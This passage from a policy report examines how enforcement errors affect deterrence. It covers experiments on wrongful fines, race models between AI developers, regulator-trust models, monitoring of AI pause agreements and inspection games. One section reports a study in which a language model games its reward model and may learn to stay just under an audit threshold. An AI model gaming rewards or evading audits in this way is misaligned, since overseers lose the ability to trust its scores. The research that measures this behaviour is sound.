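These effects are large, but so were the errors. In all three cases with errors, stealing raised the risk of a fine by only 50 percentage points, so the fine would have had to exceed €20 to deter a risk-neutral thief. The actual fine was €10, so stealing paid €5 more on average than honesty. With a fine that low, any error would have made theft profitable, so we can't infer from these results how much a small error weakens deterrence when the fine is larger than it would need to be without errors.

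For the second study, Rizzolli and Stanca recruited another 144 students and gave each a single choice. Of those who started with €10, 92% (33 of 36) stole when honest students risked a fine, and 75% (27 of 36) stole when thieves might escape one. This difference is statistically significant, whereas the gap of about 5 points in the first study was only marginally significant.

### Why wrongful fines led to more theft

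One possible reason is risk aversion. Someone who is wrongly fined has passed up the gain from stealing, while someone whose violation is missed already has it. If money matters more to people who have less of it, wrongful fines have a larger effect than missed violations on the decision to steal.

Suppose a company values money at the square root of the amount it has. It has 100, would gain 44 by breaking a promise, and faces a fine of 64 if found in violation. A wrongful fine cuts its money from 100 to 36, which lowers the value from 10 to 6, a loss of 4. A violator that escapes the fine keeps 144 instead of 80, which raises the value from about 8.9 to 12, a gain of about 3.1. Raising the rate of wrongful fines by one percentage point therefore weakens deterrence about 1.3 times as much as raising the rate of missed violations by one point.

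Rizzolli and Stanca also considered two psychological reasons. People may be loss averse, meaning that they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and a wrongful fine leaves an honest person worse off than at the start. They may also resent wrongful punishment in itself, because they obeyed the law and were punished anyway.

To separate these from risk aversion, Rizzolli and Stanca changed how much money some students started with. The table gives the results of the second study.

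| Starting money | Error | Money after stealing | Money after not stealing | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Half of thieves escape the fine | €10 or €20 | €10 | 75.0% |
| €20 | Half of honest students pay the fine | €20 | €10 or €20 | 77.8% |
| €10 | Half of honest students pay the fine | €10 | €0 or €10 | 91.7% |
| €0 | Half of thieves escape the fine | €0 or €10 | €0 | 94.4% |

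Stealing gives a student a better chance of having €20 instead of €10 in the first two rows, and of having €10 instead of nothing in the last two. If students particularly disliked losses or wrongful punishment, theft would have been clearly higher in the second row than in the first, and higher in the third than in the fourth. The differences are about 3 points, and one is in the opposite direction. Theft depended on the amount of money at stake, and the kind of error made no clear difference once that amount was equal.

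Rizzolli and Stanca conclude that risk aversion explains the whole asymmetry. That is plausible, although €10 is a small sum to be risk-averse about. The students received no fee for attending, so some may instead have hated the idea of going home with nothing, which was possible only in the last two rows. Under either explanation, the result gives little support to the idea that wrongful penalties are especially likely to make people break rules.

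### Paying into a common fund

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, tested the two errors on a different kind of offence, failing to contribute to something that benefits everyone. They put 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen into groups of five and gave each student 20 points. Each point a student put into a common fund gave every member of the group 0.3 points, or 1.5 in total, while each point a student kept was worth 1 to that student alone.

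The experimenters then fined students for each point they kept. At the higher fine of 0.8 per point, keeping a point earned only 0.2, so contributing it was the better choice. At the lower fine of 0.6, keeping it was still slightly more profitable. Finally, the experimenters introduced errors with a probability of 25% or 50%. Depending on the condition, a student affected by an error either paid the full fine of 12 or 16 points, whatever they had contributed, or paid no fine, whatever they had kept.

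Without fines, students contributed about a quarter of their points. The higher fine, applied without errors, raised this to 86%. Errors cut contributions by 23% to 42%, depending on the fine and the error rate. Wrongful fines and missed fines reduced contributions by about the same amount in three of the four versions. In the fourth, with the higher fine and a 50% error rate, students contributed 1.7 fewer points with wrongful fines than with missed ones.

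The size of the fall in contributions fit the theory less well. With the higher fine, either error rate made it profitable to keep everything, so purely self-interested students should have stopped contributing, but most contributions continued. With the lower fine, keeping everything was already profitable without errors, so introducing them should have changed nothing, but contributions still fell. Under the deterrence condition, people would switch suddenly from compliance to violation, but real people seem to respond more gradually. No group repeated the error-free round for comparison, so some of the fall might have happened without the errors, though Markussen and colleagues doubt that this matters much.

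They also measured which error the students disliked more. In a survey of about half the students, 58% rated a wrongful fine as unfair or very unfair, compared with 45% for a missed fine. The survey paid students for guessing the most common answer, so it measured what they thought others believed. The students then stated how much they would pay to have one error instead of the other, knowing that the group's median answer could decide which one they got.

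Somebody interested only in money would pay to avoid wrongful fines, because they cost the group points without punishing anyone who kept too much. At a 25% error rate, such a person would pay 3 points with the lower fine and 4 with the higher one, and students offered 3.8 and 4.6 on average. At 50%, the predicted payments are 6 and 8, and students offered 4.2 and 5.5. So the students preferred missed violations to wrongful fines, but this experiment, like the one in Milan, found no aversion to wrongful punishment beyond what their earnings justified. However, the students read instructions about points and fines, and losing 16 points is much less harmful than going to prison or, for a company, losing its reputation.

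After groups had voted on which error to face, students who got wrongful fines contributed 1.3 points more than before, while those who got missed fines contributed slightly less. Markussen and colleagues suggest that voting for missed fines looks like a sign that the voter plans to keep their points. The decrease was barely significant, so this result is tentative.

The students never had the option to abolish the fines, which would have tested their support for the institution more directly. They might well have abolished them, since in almost every version they earned less under error-prone fines than in the first round, when there were no fines.

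### When people decide whom to punish

In both of these experiments, a computer imposed the fines at rates the researchers had set. But real enforcers can punish less when they distrust the evidence.

In *Enforcement and Compliance in an Uncertain World*, Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2009) had a participant decide whom to punish. As Markussen and colleagues describe the experiment, members of a fixed group chose whether to contribute to a common fund, and the participant acting as monitor received error-prone information about their choices. The information could wrongly implicate contributors or wrongly clear non-contributors. At first the two kinds of error had indistinguishable effects. After several rounds, contributions fell faster when the information wrongly implicated contributors, because monitors who feared punishing the wrong person punished less often. Members who had experienced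 an error themselves responded about equally to either kind.

Some monitors could pay for error-free information or use faulty information for free. Wrongly implicating participants reduced contributions more when the monitor had chosen the faulty information than when the researchers had imposed it, although monitors made up for this by punishing more often. People apparently hold it against an enforcer who could have paid for accurate information but chose not to.

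Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, studied whether larger fines also make enforcers more reluctant to punish. They paired participants and set aside money for charity in each pair, which one participant could take. If that participant left the money alone, it might still disappear by chance. The other participant saw only whether the money was gone, and if so could impose a fine at no cost to themselves. The experiment used two sizes of fine and two levels of uncertainty.

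In their model, the person judging weighs a possible wrongful fine against a possible unpunished theft. They punish if

α × *F* × (probability of innocence) ≤ *A* × (probability of guilt),

where *A* is the amount stolen and α is how much more they mind a euro of wrongful fine than a euro of unpunished theft. Suppose half of the participants take the money, and half of the money left alone disappears by chance. When the money is gone, the probability of guilt is two-thirds. If the fine equals the amount stolen, everyone with an α of up to 2 will punish. If the fine doubles, only those with an α of up to 1 will. And if deterrence works so well that only one participant in five takes the money, the probability of guilt falls to one-third, and even the smaller fine is acceptable only to those with an α of up to 0.5.

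The participants behaved as the model predicts. A higher fine made them significantly less willing to punish, but only when they were unsure of guilt. Potential takers anticipated this, so the higher fine deterred them less than it would have if punishment had stayed as frequent. Uncertainty about guilt led to considerably more taking. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel report that people acting as judges cared far more about wrongful punishment than about missed violations.

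Aversion to wrongful punishment therefore seems to be stronger in people who impose penalties than in those who risk paying them. Not all the evidence fits this. Feess and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Baumann and Friehe (2015) in which the size of the sanction did not affect how often people punished, and one by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) in which people punished each other just as often when their information got worse. Markussen and colleagues cite work by Sonnemans and van Dijk in which participants acting as judges tended to convict too often.

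If the effect is real, the enforcer's rates of penalising correct and mistaken reports (*c* and *d*) depend on the size of the fine. With the assessor and the careful enforcer from earlier sections, a fine of 150 deters a developer that would gain 100 by breaking its promise. Suppose legislators double the fine to 300, and the enforcer becomes so cautious that it penalises only 35% of correct reports instead of 90%, and 10% of mistaken ones instead of 30%. A violation now raises the average penalty by only 81, so the developer is better off breaking its promise. These figures are invented, and Feess and colleagues report that higher fines had a weaker effect, not a reversed one as in this example.

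### Frequent mild checks or rare severe ones

Risk-averse people should be deterred more by a rare, severe fine than by a frequent, mild one with the same expected cost, and in some laboratory experiments they are. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that raising the severity of punishment deterred more than an equivalent rise in its probability. Markussen and colleagues describe a similar result from DeAngelo and Charness's experiment on speeding. Friesen notes that studies of actual crime tend to find the opposite.

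Severe punishment has limits in the laboratory too. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (2010) describes an experiment in which punishment failed to sustain contributions to a common fund when it was unlikely to be carried out and people often got away with not contributing.

A recent machine-learning experiment favours frequent, mild checks. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores the language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The language model may learn to write answers that score well without being good. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a kind of cheating and tests whether audits reduce it. In the audits, two stronger reward models rescored a random share of the answers. An audited answer received the stronger models' score, minus a fine if its original score had been too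 inflated.

Wang and colleagues held the expected fine constant by pairing a 2% chance of an audit with a fine of 50, a 5% chance with a fine of 20, and a 20% chance with a fine of 5. Other language models then compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before this stage of training. The trained model won 66.6% of the comparisons without audits, 67.2% with a 2% chance of an audit, and 71.4% with a 20% chance. Across all three audit settings, a tenfold increase in the frequency of audits raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5).

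The rare audits halved the share of the model's score gain that reflected no real improvement, from 41% to 20%, but the answers were hardly any better.

This finding may not apply to deterrence in general, because Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how training works. A rare, enormous fine changes the model abruptly on the basis of a few answers, whereas small fines adjust it steadily. A company that reads about a large fine does not change its whole way of doing business because of that one event.

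The second reason is that each audit also replaced an inaccurate score with a more accurate one, so frequent audits gave the model better feedback as well as more fines. Wang and colleagues tested this by running audits without fines at the 5% rate. The win rate rose by only 1.4 points, and they concluded that deterrence caused most of the improvement. But they did not run the same test at 20%. If the benefit of better feedback grew in proportion to the number of audits, it would be about 5.6 points at 20%, which is more than the whole improvement of 4.8 points.

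The experiment also provides little evidence about wrongful penalties, because the stronger models' scores define what counts as cheating. It compares different audit frequencies and penalty sizes while holding audit accuracy fixed. Its subjects are models with between one and two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators.

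The experiment also included targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever two reward models disagreed about it by more than a set amount. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, as if the model had learned to stay under it. The excess was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the difference could be due to chance. If developers did the same, assessors would see results cluster just inside the published limits. The xAI model that scored 49% against a limit of 50% would fit this pattern, though a single score is not enough to establish it.

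### From students to AI companies

None of these experiments used AI companies or their employees as subjects, and apparently no published experiment on assessment errors has. Conclusions about AI developers are therefore inferences. Even experiments about firms tend to use students. In Luengo, Caffera and Chávez (2019), *Uncertain penalties and compliance*, for example, university students played polluting companies facing uncertain fines. A field trial of pollution auditors comes closer because it involved real factories.

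Both kinds of error reduced compliance in experiments on stealing and on contributions to a fund, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI developers. It depends only on people noticing that errors make honesty less rewarding, which a company with lawyers and accountants should do at least as well as a student. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because the experimenters told students the exact error rates, mostly 25% or 50%, while a developer has to guess how often an assessor errs and may guess wrongly.

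The extra effect of wrongful penalties is probably smaller for a rich company. If the company in the square-root example had 10,000 instead of 100, a wrongful penalty would weaken deterrence only about 0.2% more than a missed violation. The difference would grow again if the penalty threatened the company's survival, as a ban on selling its main model might. It could also grow if the managers making the decision expected to lose their jobs over a finding of a violation, since they cannot spread that risk as shareholders can.

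Publicity might also make wrongful findings more harmful to deterrence than they were in the laboratory. Rizzolli and Stanca point out that nobody in their experiment learned who had paid a fine, so shame played no part. They expect that publicising fines would discourage theft when the only errors are missed violations, because honest people can be sure of avoiding the shame. It would do little when honest people are fined too. Newspapers will report an accusation that a frontier developer broke a safety promise, whether or not the accusation is true.

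It is harder to say whether companies would show the same restraint as the students. A quarter of the Milan students refused to steal even when half of all thieves escaped, and the Copenhagen students kept contributing when it cost them money. Some employees of AI companies care deeply about safety and might refuse to help their company break a promise, or might report it. But the students had no investors and no competitor about to release a better model, and they gave up only a few euros.

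Repeated dealings could strengthen or weaken deterrence. The Milan students met a new partner each time and learned the results only at the end, whereas a developer will face the same regulator for years. The developer can contest mistaken findings, which the students could not do, but it may contest correct ones just as vigorously. In Dickson and colleagues' experiment, the harm from wrongful implications emerged only over several rounds, as monitors lost the will to punish, so a short experiment would have missed it.

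The results about enforcers may transfer better than those about offenders, because officials and judges, like the participants who judged the missing charity money, are individuals deciding whether to punish somebody else. Officials and judges would be deciding about far larger sums, often on doubtful evidence. If they hesitate for the same reason as the participants, raising the maximum fine for AI developers without improving the evidence may lead to fewer penalties, and to less additional deterrence than the size of the fine suggests.

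## Detection in models of races between AI developers

Unlike the students in these experiments, an AI developer can lose a market by behaving honestly. Its gain from falling short (*g*) therefore includes whatever it wins by finishing ahead of a rival. Suppose skipping promised tests saves a developer 10, and the earlier release raises its chance of winning a market worth 200 from 50% to 80%. Then *g* is 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 70. With the assessor and careful enforcer from earlier sections, the penalty needed to deter the developer rises from about 14.5 to about 101.

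The timing of detection also matters more in a race, because a developer that wins the market before anyone catches it may keep its customers even after paying a fine. In addition, *g* is no longer fixed, because it depends on how careful the developer's rivals are.

### Safe and unsafe play

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for one large prize. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs a little and moves it forward one step, while unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that wins by playing unsafe has a probability *pr* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it earned.

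Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to work out which strategy a population of developers settles on. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculate their best strategy.

In the main examples, *s* is 1.5, a safe race takes 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000, or 100 per round of a safe race. The table shows a developer's average earnings per round, excluding the small income from products sold along the way. An unsafe winner collects the prize in fewer rounds, so it earns an average of 150 per round multiplied by its chance of avoiding a disaster.

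| Risk of disaster (*pr*) | Both play safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

At a risk of 20%, both developers play unsafe and earn more than if both played safe. At 60%, both still play unsafe because a developer that plays safe alone would lose the race, but they earn less than if both played safe. At 90%, safe play spreads through the population.

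Two thresholds for *pr* separate these zones. Developers earn more when both play unsafe than when both play safe if *s* × (1 − *pr*) is greater than 1, so *pr* must be below 1 − 1/*s*. Safe play spreads if it earns more than unsafe play against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, multiplied by *s* for its higher speed and by 1 − *pr* for the chance of avoiding disaster. Safe play therefore spreads if 1/2 is greater than 3/2 × *s* × (1 − *pr*), so *pr* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

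With *s* = 1.5, the boundaries are at risks of 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers would be better off if everyone played safe, but they play unsafe. Up to a risk of about 0.67, a developer gains by playing unsafe even against a safe rival. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it would rather play safe if its rival does, but it plays unsafe because it fears being the only one to play safe.

The model counts only what the developers earn, which makes the low-risk zone too large if a disaster would also harm other people. If that harm equaled the value of the prize, the zone's lower boundary would fall from 33% to about 17%. If it were nine times the value of the prize, the boundary would be about 3%. For the severe risks in safety frameworks, there may be hardly any low-risk zone.

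### Sanctions for everyone or only for those who commit

A sanction in this model slows a developer down. A slowdown of 1 reduces an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes it slower than any safe rival. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be an order to pause training or delay a release.

An institution that slows every unsafe developer helps in the middle zone, where safe play raises earnings from 30 to 50 in the example with a 60% risk. It does harm in the low-risk zone, where earnings fall from 60 to 50 when the risk is 20%. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing unsafe play only in the middle zone, but it would have to know the risk in advance. People often learn the risk of a new technology only when many already use it and changing course is difficult.

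Han and colleagues therefore let each developer choose, before the race, whether to commit to playing safe. The commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that refuses can play unsafe without punishment, but one that commits and then plays unsafe can be slowed down by its rival or by an outside institution.

In the low-risk zone, most developers refuse to commit and race ahead, which is more profitable for both. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful developers commit, play safe with others that commit, and punish those that cheat. They play unsafe against developers that refuse to commit, so refusing brings no advantage. At higher risks, most developers play safe without committing.

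This result partly supports Anthropic's argument that some safeguards make sense only if competitors adopt them too. But it relies on careful developers abandoning their own safety measures when a rival won't commit, and on punishment being effective. If the cheat's rival does the punishing and loses as much speed as the cheat does, some cheating persists.

### Sanctions with a catch rate below one

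Han and colleagues assume that the sanctioner always knows which developers played unsafe, never accuses a safe developer and acts immediately. Suppose instead that an assessor catches, on average, only a share *a* of unsafe rounds, and that each catch slows the developer by 1 for one round. Over 100 rounds, the share caught is usually close to *a*, so an unsafe developer's average speed is about 1.5 − *a*. Using this speed in the model gives the following results.

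| Catch rate (*a*) | Average speed of an unsafe developer | Safe play spreads if the risk of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

Raising the catch rate from zero to 0.4 achieves little, because the unsafe developer still finishes first and takes the whole prize. Once the rate passes 0.5, the unsafe developer loses its lead and safe play spreads at any level of risk. If the sanction applies to every developer, safe play spreads even where risk is low, so better detection also brings over-regulation. If the sanction applies only to developers that have committed to safety, those in the low-risk zone can avoid it by not committing. But developers that commit and then cheat do well when the catch rate is low, so voluntary commitments still need detection.

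Wrongful findings fit into the same calculation. If the assessor also reports a share *b* of safe rounds, safe developers slow down too. An unsafe developer then loses its lead only if

(*a* − *b*) × slowdown > *s* − 1.

This is the basic deterrence condition, with the slowdown as the penalty and the extra speed as the gain. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, a slowdown of 1 meets this condition, but a slowdown of 0.7 narrowly fails to.

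A single decisive sanction works better in this race than many small ones. Suppose the assessor investigates once, at the start, and the enforcer slows down any developer caught for the whole race. At a 60% risk of disaster, safe play spreads if the catch rate is above about 24%, compared with 50% when slowdowns are scattered through the race. The average loss of speed is the same for a given catch rate, but a developer caught at the start always loses the race, while scattered slowdowns may only shorten its lead. Frequent, mild audits worked better in the language-model experiment in the previous section, but the model there was not competing for a single prize.

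If the assessor wrongly catches a safe developer at the start, the rival wins. When both developers belong to the scheme and each has a 10% chance of being wrongly caught, each loses the race 9% of the time because only it is caught and wins 9% of the time because only its rival is. The mistakes therefore have little effect on members' average chances of winning. But if the rival is outside the scheme, only the member can lose this way, which gives developers another reason not to join.

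### How people react to an unsafe rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs for about nine rounds on average. Unsafe play again moved them 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more in each round, but it increased the risk that the winner would lose everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

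Participants often played unsafe even when the risk could reach 90%. Contrary to the hypotheses registered in advance, they did so about as often as when the maximum risk was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern, found in later exploratory analysis, was among participants who were level with their rival and had just played safe. Their odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had also played safe. Participants who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses.

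Nobody assessed or punished the participants, and they could see exactly what their rival had done. By inference, a missed violation may do more damage in a race than in the basic theory, because rivals who notice it may break their own promises in response. A wrongful finding of a violation could have the same effect if rivals believe it. The evidence for both effects is weak, because the pattern is exploratory and the participants were not running companies.

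### Users who can tell good regulators from bad

The race model assumes that the enforcer will do its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators that may cut corners to save money. In its model, users choose whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to build it safely, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules.

A developer gains by complying if the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators that enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. In the main examples, the penalty is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so if every user adopts, more than a third of regulators must enforce the rules for compliance to be worthwhile. But regulators receive the same funding whether they enforce or not, so eventually none of them enforce the rules, and no penalty, however severe, deters developers.

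One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In one example, enforcement costs a regulator 0.5, and catching an unsafe developer earns it 1.5 after the cost of punishment. Regulators then gain by enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once enforcement has made most developers safe, there are too few violations to make enforcement worthwhile, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. Alalawi and colleagues find that this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

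A better remedy is discerning users, who adopt AI only under regulators with a good reputation. A careless regulator then loses its funding, which is 4 in the example, so enforcing at a cost of 0.5 is worthwhile even when every developer is safe. If the cost is 5, enforcing is not worthwhile, and users may go without a technology that would have benefited them even if it was not fully safe.

Alalawi and colleagues assume that users know every regulator's reputation accurately. If users sometimes mistake one kind of regulator for the other, a regulator gains by enforcing only if its funding, multiplied by how much enforcing raises its chance of being trusted, exceeds the cost of enforcing. With funding of 4, enforcing has to raise that chance by more than 12.5 percentage points if it costs 0.5, and by more than 75 points if it costs 3. Errors in judging regulators thus weaken regulators' incentive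 to enforce, in the same way that errors in judging developers weaken developers' incentives.

A careless regulator can also, in effect, wrongly penalize safe developers, because discerning users reject every product it oversees.

### Commentators as assessors

Users rely on others to tell them which regulators or developers to trust. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds commentators to the model, such as journalists, who provide this information. They can pay to investigate, which always gives the right answer, or guess for free, which gives a wrong answer with a set probability.

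If commentators investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products and developers build safe ones, even if regulators do nothing. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. If commentators investigate regulators instead, they help users reject careless regulators, but safe development still depends on regulators enforcing the rules, and therefore on the cost of enforcement.

Even guesses by commentators could deter unsafe development if they were accurate enough. In the model, a developer earns 4 if users adopt its product and saves 0.5 by making it unsafe. If commentators wrongly condemn safe products as often as they wrongly approve unsafe ones, safe products are more profitable as long as commentators are wrong less than about 44% of the time. In the main simulations, guesses are wrong half the time, so they give developers no incentive to make their products safe.

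Commentators have little reason to investigate if guessing works nearly as well. When a guess is wrong half the time and all users listen, investigating is worthwhile only if the reward for being right plus the damage from being wrong exceeds twice the cost of investigating. With a cost of 5, that sum would have to exceed 10.

Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles by choosing between two options after reading a list of payoffs. The commentators usually investigated when the reputational reward was high, and developers behaved more safely when commentators investigated them directly. These results mainly show how the two models respond to a payoff table, and are little evidence of how companies or newspapers would behave.

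The assumption that investigations are always right matters more. The Midas Project could not establish which model Google's Deep Think ran on, so real commentators may investigate diligently and still be wrong. Alalawi and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between companies. In both trust models, a developer's lost sales do not go to a competitor.

### How quickly a violation must come to light

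In a race, a correct finding can come too late to change who wins. Suppose a safe developer in the model of Han and colleagues needs 100 weeks to finish. An unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast, so it needs about 67. If the enforcer catches the unsafe developer and cuts its speed to 0.5 times the safe developer's from then on, the unsafe developer still wins unless it is caught before week 50. An assessor that always finds the violation, but only in week 55, therefore does not alter the outcome. A fine could still deter the unsafe developer if it exceeded what that developer gained from the prize.

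*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. One country has a head start, and either may secretly resume work, which Gan calls a breakout. While a country is cheating, monitoring produces findings at random times, at an average rate of *m* a month. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window, the time before the secret work gives the cheat a decisive advantage. If it arrives in time, the other country restarts its own programme.

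In the main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and 1 if the other country discovers the breakout in time. A successful breakout is therefore worth 0.7 more than cooperating and 2.2 more than a discovered breakout. Deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

If there are on average *m* findings a month, the probability of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). This probability reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires 0.383/12, or about 0.032, findings a month. At that rate the first finding takes 31 months on average, but the 32% chance of one within the window is enough to make cheating unattractive.

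### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

At the lowest rate of findings that deters, a country that breaks out anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Holding its chance of success to 10% requires *m* × *w* to equal the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.19 findings a month, six times the lowest rate that deters.

| Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Findings a month needed to hold success to 10% |
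|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| 6 months | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 3 months | 0.13 | 0.77 |

Cutting the window to three months quadruples both requirements. If monitoring stayed at 0.032 findings a month, a breakout would succeed 91% of the time and have an average payoff of about 3, so cooperation would no longer be the better choice. Monitoring at 0.19 findings a month would still deter breakouts, but any that occurred would succeed 56% of the time.

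If deterrence works perfectly, nobody breaks out, so the 68% chance of missing a breakout until it is too late doesn't matter. But some countries or companies may break their promises anyway, because they underestimate the chance of detection, value winning more than the enforcer thought, or fall short by accident. If 5% did so at the lowest monitoring rate that deters, 3.4% of the total would go undetected until it was too late. At the higher monitoring rate, only 0.5% would.

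A fine imposed after a release can discourage the next violation, but it cannot undo harm from a model already in use. Applying these figures to companies is an inference, in which the response window would be the time between a skipped test and a release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. If that window is three months and the enforcer needs two months to act, the assessor has one month to discover the skipped test, and even deterrence then requires 0.38 findings a month.

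### What monitoring the parties will accept

In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, where *m* is the rate of findings per month. The payoff is 2.5 from cooperation and 1 from an open race, so neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which limits monitoring to 0.056 findings a month. That rate is enough for deterrence with a 12-month window, but not with a three-month window. It is also below the 0.19 findings a month needed to hold success to 10%. For both countries to accept a rate of 0.19, the multiplier would have to drop from 27 to below 8.

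The window also shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing computer chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. At first, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader, but after two years it needs only 5.7. The countries will not pay for enough deterrence once the window falls below about 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, cooperation can be sustained only until month 11.

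Detection also deters only if somebody will act on it. Gan replaced the game's risks with those of the scenario used in the rest of the model, in which a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. With these risks, a country that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. So no amount of monitoring deters a breakout until about six months into the pause, when safety research has made racing less dangerous.

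Gan assumes that every finding is true. Suppose that false findings occur while both countries comply, at a tenth of the rate of true findings during a breakout, and that a false finding ends the agreement. If the rate of true findings is 0.032 a month, a false finding would end a 36-month pause early about 11% of the time. At 0.19 a month, this would happen about half the time. Tighter monitoring would catch breakouts sooner, but it could also end the pause by mistake unless the monitors checked each finding before anyone acted on it, and the time spent checking would shorten the window.

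### Results that depend on simplifications

The sudden change at a catch rate of 0.5 depends on the winner taking everything. If the developer in second place also earned substantial profits, every slowdown would reduce an unsafe developer's profits, and deterrence would improve more gradually as the catch rate rose.

The boundaries between the zones apply only to races between two developers. If safe developers share the prize equally, one that develops unsafely instead can take it all. With two developers and *s* = 1.5, this is profitable unless the risk of disaster exceeds 67%. With twelve, each can expect only a twelfth of the prize from developing safely, so developing unsafely is profitable unless the risk exceeds 94%. A race with more developers would therefore need stronger deterrence, at least if they had similar chances of winning.

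The figures in Gan's model depend on payoffs chosen for illustration. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 50% chance of detection, which means about 0.058 findings a month over a 12-month window. That rate is just above what the countries would pay for, so the agreement would fail from the start.

The assumption that findings arrive at a steady rate matters most for preventing harm. It implies that longer or more intensive monitoring would eventually expose any secret programme, but a well-hidden one may leave no trace. Suppose 30% of breakouts are undetectable. Deterrence is still possible with a 12-month window, because a rate of about 0.05 findings a month for the other 70% would bring the overall chance of detection to 32%. But at least 30% of attempts would succeed however intensive the monitoring, so the success rate could not be held to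 10%.

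## What makes assessors accurate or lenient

The race models, like the basic theory, take the catch rate as given. In practice, it depends on how hard an assessor chooses to look and what it chooses to report. These choices depend on what the assessor earns, what the work costs and whom it is afraid to upset. A developer that pays the assessor or controls its access can influence all three.

### When a larger fine brings fewer inspections

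An inspection game is a simple model of how hard an assessor looks for violations. An inspector chooses whether to inspect while a developer chooses whether to break its promise. The inspector loses *k* if it inspects and *L*, in blame or reputation, if it misses a violation, whether or not it inspected. It loses nothing from a false alarm, and the enforcer penalises every developer the inspector reports.

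If a share *v* of developers violate, an inspection saves the inspector *v* × *a* × *L* on average, so inspecting is worthwhile only if this exceeds *k*. With more violations than that, the inspector would always inspect and developers would stop violating. With fewer, it would never inspect and they would start again. The two sides balance where the inspector is indifferent, at a violation rate of

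*v* = *k*/(*aL*).

The developer must be indifferent too. If the inspector inspects with probability *q*, a violation raises the average penalty by *q*(*a* − *b*)*F*, which has to equal the gain *g*. The inspection rate is therefore

*q* = *g*/((*a* − *b*)*F*).

In the table, *k* is 1, *g* is 100 and *b* is 0.1, and each later row changes one figure in the first.

| | Violations | Inspections | Average loss to a compliant developer |
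|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: *a* = 0.5, *L* = 20, *F* = 400 | 10% | 62.5% | 25 |
| Fine twice as large: *F* = 800 | 10% | 31% | 25 |
| Better inspections: *a* = 0.8 | 6.25% | 36% | 14 |
| Missed violations cost the inspector twice as much: *L* = 40 | 5% | 62.5% | 25 |

Doubling the fine does not reduce violations. Violating becomes less attractive at first, but the inspector then has less to find and halves its inspections, which makes violating as attractive as before. Better inspections do reduce violations, because each one is more likely to save the inspector from blame. They also reduce what compliant developers lose to wrongful penalties.

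If the inspector also loses *M* from a false alarm, the violation rate becomes (*k* + *bM*)/(*aL* + *bM*). With *a* = 0.8 and *M* = 5, it rises from 6.25% to about 9%, because an inspector who fears accusing the innocent inspects only when violations are more common.

### Objections to the paradox

Game theorists call this result the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate about it. Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) asked whether a single game between two players is enough to support it. Andreozzi (2004) found that rewarding inspectors can increase crime, contrary to the last row of the table. In laboratory experiments, higher punishments did reduce inspections, but offenders also responded to them more than the theory predicts.

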